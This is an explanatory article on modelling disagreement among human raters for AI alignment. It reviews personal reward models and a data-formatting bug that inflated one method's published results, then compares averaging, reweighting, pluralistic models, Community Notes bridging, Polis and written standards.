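Suppose a rater gives equal weight to two basis rewards, one favouring answer 1 by 3 points and the other favouring answer 2 by 1 point. Then m is 1 and v is 4. The ordinary formula gives answer 1 a probability of 73%, and this one gives it 65%. A drawback is that someone who firmly values two things equally gets the same cautious predictions as someone whose values are unknown.

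On PRISM, with about nine past choices per rater, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a single model trained on everyone. Part of this gain may come from how VRF is trained rather than from knowing the rater. When Lee and colleagues trained VRF with the ordinary formula instead, accuracy fell by 3.6 points to 58.2%, more than the 1.7 points VRF had gained over the single model. Running VRF with the average rater's weights would have been a useful check.

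### Written value profiles

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a rater's values in words rather than as a list of weights, which would mean little to the rater. One language model reads some of the rater's past ratings and writes a list of values that might explain them. A second model, trained on other raters, uses this list to predict the rater's remaining answers.

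To compare value profiles with other information, Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind and measured how much it reduced the log loss on new raters. The results for OpinionQA, a set of answers to a US opinion survey, were:

| Information about the rater | Accuracy | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0 |
| Value profile | 60.3% | 0.117 |
| Demographics | 61.0% | 0.128 |
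| Up to 32 past answers | 62.3% | 0.158 |
| Demographics and value profile | 62.4% | 0.158 |

The demographics included political ideology, which reached 59.2% by itself. Profiles were more informative than demographics in every dataset with demographic information except OpinionQA. On a set of hate-speech labels, for example, demographics raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 70.7%, while sorting raters into eight groups by value profile raised it to 73.1%. Past ratings were the most informative on all four large datasets, and profiles written by the best model kept over 70% of that information. In one of the four, ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty, rather than each person, as a rater.

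The profiles probably capture, in part, how strict each rater is. On DICES, a dataset of conversations rated for safety, sorting raters into only two groups kept 60% of the information in their past ratings. One group's profile begins with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other's with a strong reaction to overt negativity. Sorensen and colleagues describe the difference as overall sensitivity to toxicity. A model given only how often each rater had called conversations unsafe might have done nearly as well.

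A rater can read a profile and correct it, which isn't possible with the 32 numbers VISTA uses. But a profile is still a guess, since different values could explain the same ratings. People also may not want their values inferred.

### Grouping judgements by their reasons

*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups judgements instead of people, so one rater's judgements can fall into different groups if the rater judges one item out of compassion and another out of respect for the law. When raters have explained their answers, the method groups judgements with similar explanations. For judgements about duties in ValuePrism, this produced three groups, centred on care, on protection and the law, and on dignity and autonomy. Researchers can also group judgements by Schwartz's ten values or by the rater's demographics.

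The model learns an adjustment for each group and adds it to the item's embedding. For choices between answers, it also divides the difference in rewards by a number specific to the group. If the difference is 1, dividing by 0.5 gives an 88% probability that the higher-reward answer is chosen, and dividing by 2 gives 62%. The model can therefore give probabilities further from 50% for groups whose choices are more predictable.

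On the judgements about duties, the model had an AUC of 0.78, meaning it ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 78% of the time. A model trained only on majority labels had an AUC of 0.69. The first model's predicted probabilities were accurate within each group, whereas the majority model was overconfident.

However, the model can predict a judgement only if it is given the judgement's group. When groups are based on explanations, the group comes from the rater's reason for that same judgement. Someone who says that an act violates a duty to protect life has almost given the answer. The method can help explain disagreement and give reliable probabilities for a stated point of view, but this result doesn't show that it can predict what a particular rater will say about a new item.

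### Separating the population from the person

In the methods based on weighted sums, a rater's weights combine what nearly everyone likes with what is particular to that rater. A personal model can therefore beat a general-purpose reward model just by learning what the whole panel likes. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each weight in two:

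$$w_{rk} = \bar{w}_k + \delta_{rk}$$

The first part is the same for everyone, and the second is rater r's departure from it. Both can be negative. After fitting the model, a researcher can set every δ to zero and see how much accuracy falls.

Eldagla and colleagues applied the method to 200 Community Alignment raters with a median of 225 pairs each. They used only English-language data and held out whole conversation turns for testing. The existing reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0% of the test choices. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted about 67%, but the improvement came entirely from the population part. The personal parts changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, where the margin is the variation between fits.

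They checked several possible explanations. The method penalises large personal weights, but removing the penalty made no difference. Nor did looking only at the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs. They also estimated personal weights for 60 new raters, keeping the rest of the model fixed:

| Pairs from the new rater | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with population weights | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
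| Accuracy with personal weights | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% | 66.1% |

With few pairs, the personal weights fitted noise and made predictions slightly worse. With more pairs they did about as well as the population weights, but never better.

The results were similar on PRISM. The population part predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for the existing reward model. A rater's own weights predicted that rater's choices no better than another rater's weights did.

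A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same results, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data where they had planted some. They created 60 simulated raters with different likes and dislikes, all judging answers from the same pool. On one split of the data, the accuracies were:

| Weights used to predict a simulated rater's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.0% |
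| One set of weights for everyone | 52.2% |
| Another rater's weights | 57.7% |
| The rater's own estimated weights | 91.1% |
| The true planted preferences | 100% |

A second test used PRISM embeddings altered so that two groups of raters had opposite preferences. With 15 pairs per rater, personal weights predicted 88% of choices and a single set of weights predicted 57%. Before the change, personal weights had predicted only 54%.

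These controls show that the method finds strong, simple preferences when the embeddings contain them. The planted groups had exactly opposite preferences, which real people rarely do, and the paper reports results for only two strengths of planted preference. More importantly, the researchers generated the choices in both tests from the embeddings. If an embedding leaves out whatever makes one rater find an answer preachy and another find it kind, no weights can recover that difference, and neither control would reveal the problem. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

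Interpreting the weights is also difficult. As with factors, the basis rewards can be rotated without changing any prediction, so a single basis reward has no fixed meaning. The overall direction defined by the population weights doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the sample. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted two halves of a larger Community Alignment sample separately, the scores that the two directions gave to answers had a correlation of 0.92, but the directions themselves had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 would mean they were the same. Inferring values from the coefficients is therefore risky, because quite different coefficients can produce nearly the same predictions.

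### What happened to LoRe's results

Bose and colleagues originally reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single population model. They had fewer than four examples per rater, and LoRe was as accurate for new raters as for those in the training data. These results looked like strong evidence for personal reward models.

Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the code released with the paper. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation without learning anything about preferences. Fixing the bug lowered test accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. According to private correspondence between the two groups, the bug affected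 LoRe's published figures. Its effect on the 71.0% is unclear, since the faulty code produced a much higher number.

Lee and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the original figure. When they ran LoRe on PRISM, it predicted 60.0% of choices, almost exactly as many as their population model did.

Even with corrected data, LoRe did poorly on Community Alignment, with 99.5% accuracy in training but only 61% in testing. With eight basis rewards it has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 coefficients to learn, and there were only about 27,000 training pairs, so it could memorise nearly all of them. With one basis reward it did almost as well as the existing reward model. Reward Basis Decomposition has as many coefficients as LoRe but penalises large rewards, and it reached 72.5% in training and 67% in testing.

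### Why some studies find a benefit

The table compares the accuracy of models with and without information about the individual rater. The rows use different models and test data, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Data | Without personal information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | OpinionQA, survey answers | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | Simulated raters with very diverse preferences | 90.4% | 95.3% |
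| Lee and colleagues | Choices between summaries | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | PRISM | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment, new raters with 50 pairs | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The amount of data per person doesn't explain the pattern. Lee and colleagues' PRISM test showed a small gain with only about nine past choices per rater, while there was no gain for Community Alignment raters with over 250 pairs. The largest gain was on OpinionQA, which used at most 32 past answers per person.

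The kind of judgement seems to matter more. Survey questions about politics ask for opinions that people already hold, and someone's answer to one question is a good predictor of their answers to others. Two AI answers to the same prompt may differ mainly in accuracy or clarity, which most people judge similarly. Even when answers express different values, as many in Community Alignment do, a rater may choose the one that is better written.

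If raters' values affect their judgements on only a few pairs, average accuracy over all pairs will make the benefit of knowing the rater look small. Suppose that values matter for one pair in ten, and that a personal model raises accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 70%. Overall accuracy would rise by only 2 points, about as much as VRF gained on PRISM.

Ratings are also easier for a personal model to predict than choices. In DICES, the hate-speech data and PluriHarms, a model can improve its predictions just by learning how strict a rater is. In PluriHarms, a rater's own past ratings helped GPT-4.1 predict new ones. Strictness cancels out when a rater chooses between two answers, so a model can improve only by learning which kinds of answer the rater prefers. This difference may partly explain why some results were positive and others negative.

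The small gain on PRISM has other possible explanations. Lee and colleagues retrained the whole language model behind their rewards, which could have brought out features that fixed embeddings miss. Or the gain may come from the shared part of VRF. Lee and colleagues also varied how many past choices they used from each new PRISM rater, and VRF's lead over the next-best method was largest, at 1.9 points, when they used only one. One choice reveals very little about a person, so this result favours the shared part as the explanation, although the competing method may have performed badly with so little data.

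Nobody knows how much more accurate personal reward models could get, because neither PRISM nor Community Alignment includes repeated choices. In the study that had people label the same items twice, two weeks apart, they gave the same label 74% of the time. If raters were that consistent when choosing between answers, and equally consistent on every pair, a perfect model of each rater would predict only about 85% of their choices.

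### Testing a personal model

A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned anything about individuals should predict each rater's test choices in several ways and compare the results:

| Comparison | What a higher score for the rater's own weights means |
|---|---|
| Own weights and the existing reward model | The model learned something from the panel, perhaps only what everyone likes |
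| Own weights and population weights | Knowing the rater improves predictions |
| Own weights and another rater's weights | The weights contain some information about the rater |

The last two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose population weights predict 67% of a rater's choices, the rater's own weights also predict 67%, and another rater's weights predict 64%. The personal weights contain information about the rater, but estimation errors cancel the benefit. More data per rater or a stronger penalty might then help. If all three scores are equal, as they nearly were in the tests of Reward Basis Decomposition, the comparisons give no evidence that more data of the same kind would help.

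For ratings, the population model should also include each rater's average and spread. Otherwise strictness and scale use will look like personal values.

If the personal weights add nothing, the researcher should add an artificial preference to the data and check whether the model detects it. It is best to base this preference on what the answers say, so that the test also covers the embeddings. For example, the researcher could change some choices by a random half of the raters to favour whichever answer recommends seeking professional help, then do the opposite for the other half. Repeating this with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the choices changed would show how weak a preference the model can detect. If it detects the preference at 10% but not at 5%, the real data could still contain personal preferences about as weak as the 5% version.

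Another quick test can catch bugs like the one in LoRe's code. Before any processing, the researcher randomly swaps which answer in each pair is labelled "chosen", then trains and tests the model as usual. Accuracy should be close to 50%. LoRe's released code would probably still have scored far above that, because its formatting marked whichever answer had the "chosen" label. Swapping the labels after processing would miss the problem.

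The researcher should report results separately for contested pairs, using other raters' choices to decide which pairs are contested. Community Alignment makes this possible because many of its prompts have choices from at least ten people. Margins of error should come from resampling raters as well as refitting the model, because refitting shows only how much the results depend on random starting values. If the personal and population versions disagreed on 5% of the 9,010 pairs in the Community Alignment test, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.25 points, even if every pair were independent. Such a test could miss a gain of half a point but would be very unlikely to miss a gain of 2 points.

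## Deciding what to do with the disagreement

Factor analysis can show that raters 1 and 3 in the invented table judge requests one way and raters 2 and 4 another, but it can't show which pair is right. Someone still has to decide whose judgements should count, and that is a moral and political decision.

How to handle disagreement depends partly on the task. A safety filter must block or allow each request, whereas an assistant asked about euthanasia can describe several positions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can reflect diverse values. An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable.) A steerable model can adopt a particular perspective, and a distributionally pluralistic model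 gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Developers can also combine all the ratings into one answer, favour answers accepted by people who usually disagree with each other, or write down a standard and apply it to everyone.

### Averaging the ratings

The case for averaging is that it counts every rater equally, largely cancels out momentary noise, and gives a single number to act on without anyone having to judge whose values are better.

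In a sparse design, where each rater judges only some of the items, researchers should first adjust for raters' strictness, unless it reflects their moral views. Without this adjustment, an item could average higher just because stricter raters happened to judge it. The adjustment doesn't change the averages when everyone judges every item.

The average also doesn't show the split on A and B. A filter that blocks anything scoring 70 or more would block both. But after adjustment for strictness, raters 1 and 3 scored B at 60 and raters 2 and 4 scored A at 60, so each pair would have allowed one request.

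Developers who train one reward model on everyone's choices are also combining preferences, though less visibly. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a proof that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer earns a point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 raters prefer A to both alternatives. Without C, A would win by 60 points to 40, so the result depends on which other answers were included.

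Freedman proposes making the vote explicit. A jury of personal reward models ranks the possible answers, and a voting rule that anyone can inspect picks the winner. In tests with simulated raters, whose values Freedman modelled on three centuries, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the result substantially. Someone still has to choose the jury and the rule, but an explicit vote makes those choices easier to challenge.

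### Reweighting the panel

Who ends up on a panel depends on who was available and willing. If the panel differs from the people an AI system will serve, its average describes the wrong group. Researchers can correct this by weighting each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. In the invented table, the result depends on how many people in the population resemble raters 1 and 3:

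| Share of people like raters 1 and 3 | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65 | 75 | 25 | 35 |
| 50% | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 75% | 75 | 65 | 35 | 25 |

A and B tie when the two groups of raters have equal weight. A is rated more harmful if raters like 1 and 3 get more weight, and B is rated more harmful if the others do. With a threshold of 70, the weights alone determine which of the two requests the filter blocks.

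Weighting makes the results less precise. If 10 of 100 raters belong to a group that makes up 30% of the population, each of them gets a weight of 3 and everyone else gets 0.78. The weighted average is then only about as precise as an average of 69 equally weighted raters. Matching the population on age and gender may also achieve little, because these usually explain only a small part of why people disagree. Matching on factor scores would be more direct, but researchers would first need a representative sample to answer the anchor items.

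It is also unclear whether the raters should match a country's population, the system's users or the people its answers affect. Disabled people would have little influence on a nationally representative panel judging content about disability, although they would suffer most of the harm.

Choosing raters from one group changes how a model behaves. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and tuned separate models on the ratings of different groups. Models tuned on ratings from liberal, white and female raters scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than models tuned on ratings from conservative, Black and male raters, respectively. However, another language model did the scoring, so a better score means closer to that model's standard,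 which some raters may not share.

### Reporting the whole distribution

Researchers can publish all the ratings instead of a single number and let users of the data decide how to use them. Users can then see that A's average of 70 comes from ratings of 90, 70, 70 and 50. Where they can, researchers should also report how much of the spread comes from noise and from differences in how raters use the scale.

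The full set of ratings also allows fairer tests of AI systems. When an item has no objectively correct label, *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring a classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. Suppose that 90% of raters think one comment breaks the rules and 60% think another does. A classifier that flags only the first agrees with 90% of raters on that comment and 40% on the other, for an average of 65%. A classifier that flags only the second averages 35%. Scored against the majority vote, both would get 50%, although the second classifier missed the clearer case.

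Keeping every rating may help in training too. Ali and colleagues found that toxicity fell by about 53% more when they trained on all the ratings than when they used majority votes. But each answer had about three raters, so keeping all the ratings also gave the models roughly three times as many labels, and the gain may have come from the extra labels rather than from preserving disagreement.

A distributionally pluralistic model reproduces the distribution of people's answers in its own. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes *OpinionQA* and a similar collection of international surveys as widely used tests of this. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it would be a strange way to run an assistant. If 60% of people would refuse the self-harm request, the model would refuse it for a random 60% of users and answer it for the rest.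 Sorensen and colleagues add that the model would often express common opinions even when they are harmful, and that a general-purpose model has no obvious population to imitate.

### Adapting to the person

Steerable models let people with different values each have an assistant that suits them. Sorensen and colleagues argue that when a model is trained so heavily towards one perspective that it can't adopt others, it is less useful to everyone who doesn't share that perspective. Developers can let users state their preferences instead of inferring them, since personal reward models have so far predicted people's choices little better than a shared model.

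Even if an assistant could predict each user's judgements perfectly, it should not always act on them, because some requests affect other people. It should not help with stalking, for example, just because the user sees no harm in it. Developers therefore have to limit which perspectives a model may adopt, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that such limits can be subjective or arbitrary. They also warn that steering a model by broad labels such as nationality or religion can produce stereotypes.

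A model can also adapt to an organisation. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) describes tests of how closely models followed organisations' own decision policies. In one domain, the models' decisions were about equally accurate, even though their decision processes differed widely in how well they matched the policy. An organisation that checks only the decisions may therefore not notice that a model is applying different values.

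### Showing several reasonable views

The argument for Overton pluralism is that AI advice influences people's judgements, so an assistant that confidently gives one answer to a contested question may push many users in the same direction. Presenting several answers encourages them to think for themselves. A factor can help with this, because its highest-loading items show which questions divide people, and raters at each end can explain their reasons. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train even a single small model to give several answers.

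Deciding which answers count as reasonable is difficult. Sorensen and colleagues include an answer if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would accept it. Under the second criterion, a popular factual error could qualify. They acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has, although language models do this poorly. Presenting several views also doesn't help a filter, which must either block a request or allow it.

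### Community Notes and agreement across sides

Bridging means favouring what people on opposite sides of a factor both accept. Community Notes is the best-known large system that does this. Users of the social network X write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X displays a note if enough contributors with different points of view find it helpful.

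The system predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

This is a one-factor model like the one used for sparse tables. The overall mean is μ, and the rater term i_u measures the rater's generosity. The rater factor f_u and note factor f_n are positions on a single dimension, which the system estimates from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side. The note term i_n is the helpfulness that remains after allowing for generosity and viewpoint.

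According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main conditions for publishing a note are a note term of at least 0.40 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. The note must also pass other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. Notes with a term of −0.08 or less get the status "Not Helpful" (*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026), and those with a term between −0.08 and 0.40 need more ratings.

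Suppose 80 raters with a factor of +1 and 20 with a factor of −1 judge two notes. The overall mean is 0.2 and all the rater terms are zero.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the side of 80 | 80 | 56 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the side of 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Share of all raters who found it helpful | 80% | 70% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For note 1, the two sides' averages are 1 and 0. The midpoint is 0.5, and subtracting the overall mean leaves a note term of 0.3. For note 2, both sides average 0.7, which leaves a note term of 0.5. Only note 2 qualifies, although more people found note 1 helpful. The calculation gives the two sides equal weight regardless of size, so 20 people on one side count as much as 80 on the other. Reweighting a panel to match a population instead weights each side by its share of that population.

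The real system also penalises large values, which this example ignores. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the factors, so the model tends to attribute support to a shared viewpoint when it can. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on the note term has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness:

$$i_n = \bar{r} \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

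Here k is the number of ratings and r̄ is their average after removing the overall mean, the rater terms and the effect of viewpoint. Note 2 has an r̄ of 0.5, so it would need at least 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

To pass the threshold, a note therefore needs enough ratings as well as agreement among raters. X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that Laprevotte studied from November 2025 to August 2026, or about 11%. Among notes that failed only because of their note term, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. In November 2025, X began using a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

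*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose ratings follow the estimated quality of notes more closely, after allowing for viewpoint. On heavily rated notes, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current method's accuracy. But it has a weakness similar to that of Dawid and Skene's method, because raters may appear unreliable if they have uncommon reasons that the viewpoint factor doesn't capture.

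Supporters value bridging because no single group, including the company, controls which notes appear. Meta, for example, presents its version on its *Community Notes* page as a way to draw on more voices than professional fact-checkers provide. Research that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. X also asks some people to rate randomly chosen notes, so that it doesn't rely on those who came across the post themselves. Of these raters' "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings for published notes, 90.8% were "helpful". This is good evidence that people find the notes acceptable, though it doesn't directly test their accuracy.

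### When a minority is right

Bridging treats a note that one side rejects the same way whether the note is true or false. If note 1 correctly reported an election result that the smaller side refused to accept, it would still have a note term of 0.3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, studied 1.9 million notes and data on political positions in 13 countries. They found that the system identifies the main political divide well but intervenes too little on the most polarizing content because it requires agreement across that divide. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* similarly describes how the features that make people across the political spectrum trust the notes also limit them on divisive subjects.

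*Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed data in which X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 6.7% of notes about immigration. Some of that gap may be because the notes about immigration were worse or more opinionated.

People can also disagree in ways that a single factor misses. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings. Adding a second factor reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6.0%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the second factor as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme values on it. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of the fifth that divided people least on the second factor and 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most.

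Adding the second factor to X's model would not by itself make these notes qualify, because their note terms would stay low. It would show that people at one end of that factor find them helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open what to do with that information. Requiring agreement on both factors would be stricter than the current rule, while requiring it on either would be looser.

Rewarding agreement can also remove some minority views from the data. In September 2022, the programme began raising contributors' scores when their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and new contributors needed a minimum score before they could write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. They conclude that people adapted their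 ratings to the expected result, though other changes may have contributed, since Elon Musk bought the company that October. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest instead weighting raters by how stable their judgements are, which would let consistent dissenters keep their influence.

A bridging rule gives the lowest score to a view that few people on either side accept. Some moral reforms began as such views. Freedman imagines that an AI built in 1956 and aligned to its makers' values would now be holding back moral change. A bridging rule used then could have had a similar effect if both sides had shared the same prejudice.

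Bridging also needs a default for cases where the sides disagree. Community Notes shows no note, which leaves the post as it was. A filter has no equally neutral default. After adjusting for strictness, with a threshold of 70, raters 1 and 3 would block only A, and raters 2 and 4 would block only B. A filter that needs both sides' agreement to block a request would allow A and B, while one that needs their agreement to allow a request would block them.

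### Polis

Polis, an online tool for public consultations, applies a similar idea to groups. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Polis uses principal component analysis to place participants on a map, with people who voted alike close together, and then divides them into groups. To find statements with support in every group, it multiplies the groups' estimated probabilities of agreeing with each statement. A statement with 95% agreement in one group and 20% in another scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, while one with 65% and 60% agreement scores 0.39.

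Polis also shows the statements that distinguish each group, so a minority view can stay visible even if the other groups reject it. This makes its bridging less harmful to correct minority views, as long as decision-makers read more than the list of shared statements. Its groups may still divide a continuum at an arbitrary point.

### A single written standard

The last option is to write down what the system should do instead of asking what each rater personally thinks. People can read a standard before it affects them, criticise its wording and expect the same treatment for the same request. If an AI refuses someone's request, they can learn which rule applied, whereas an average harm score of 71 would not explain the refusal. A standard can also protect minorities, because a rule against harassing a religious group still applies even if most raters find the harassment funny.

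Detailed guidelines also make raters agree more, as the experiment with hateful posts showed. Resnick and colleagues note that many platforms treat their policies as defining a correct answer for every post. On this view, disagreement about whether a post is "dehumanizing" means the post is hard to judge, but doesn't change the right answer. Others treat a policy as general guidance, so a post is more dehumanizing the more raters judge it to be so.

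The main objection to a standard is that it moves the disagreement to the people who write it. Ali and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI, a method that trains models on principles written in advance, for bypassing human disagreement and risking a narrow set of values. Written rules also leave room for disagreement. If a standard prohibits help with "serious" harm, raters 1 and 2 may still disagree about which of A and B is serious.

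Measuring disagreement can improve a standard by showing which items it most needs to settle explicitly. These are the items with the highest loadings, where people will otherwise apply their own values. After drafting the standard, the developer can ask raters from both ends of the factor to apply it. If their answers still differ along that factor, the wording leaves too much room for interpretation. If they apply it consistently but one side objects to the results, the wording is clear and the dispute is about what the standard should require.

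### Profiling raters and choosing the factors

Reweighting by values, adapting to individuals and bridging all require estimating where people stand on a factor, and these estimates can reveal someone's politics or religion. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs. Organisations can produce such data without a questionnaire. For example, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated the positions of over a million raters from ratings that X publishes for anyone to download.

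People who agree to rate AI answers may not have agreed to have their values profiled. An employer could use the scores to drop raters who give inconvenient answers, or to assemble a panel that will reach a chosen conclusion. Researchers should therefore ask for specific consent to the profiling, keep the scores away from anyone who decides on pay or hiring, and publish only group results where those are enough. The risks are greater in some places. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that expanding the programme outside the United States could be risky under repressive governments and during some elections, crises and conflicts.

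Whoever chooses the factors also influences the result. A panel that rates only sexual content can't reveal a divide over privacy, so a bridging rule based on its ratings would ignore that divide. The most active raters have more influence too. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small minority of contributors gives a disproportionate share of the ratings and is much more politically polarized than the rest. X uses a single factor to avoid fitting noise, so its rule accounts for only one kind of disagreement.

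With two factors, the choice of rotation can change which items a rule rejects. In the earlier example, requests about drugs had loadings of 7 and 7 before rotation and 9.9 and 0 afterwards. If a rule rejected any item with a loading above 8 on either factor, these requests would pass before rotation and fail after it, although both versions predict the same ratings. A rule based on an item's distance from the centre would give the same result both times, because rotation leaves that distance at 9.9.

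Researchers can inform these choices, but people affected by the system should have a say in them. A developer could publish the items, the factors and the decision rule, then list the requests whose outcome changes under other reasonable choices. In the invented table, a filter with a threshold of 50 would block A and B and allow C and D whether it used the plain average, any of the weights in the table or agreement between the two sides. With a threshold of 70, the outcome for A and B depends on the method, so people need to discuss those two requests.
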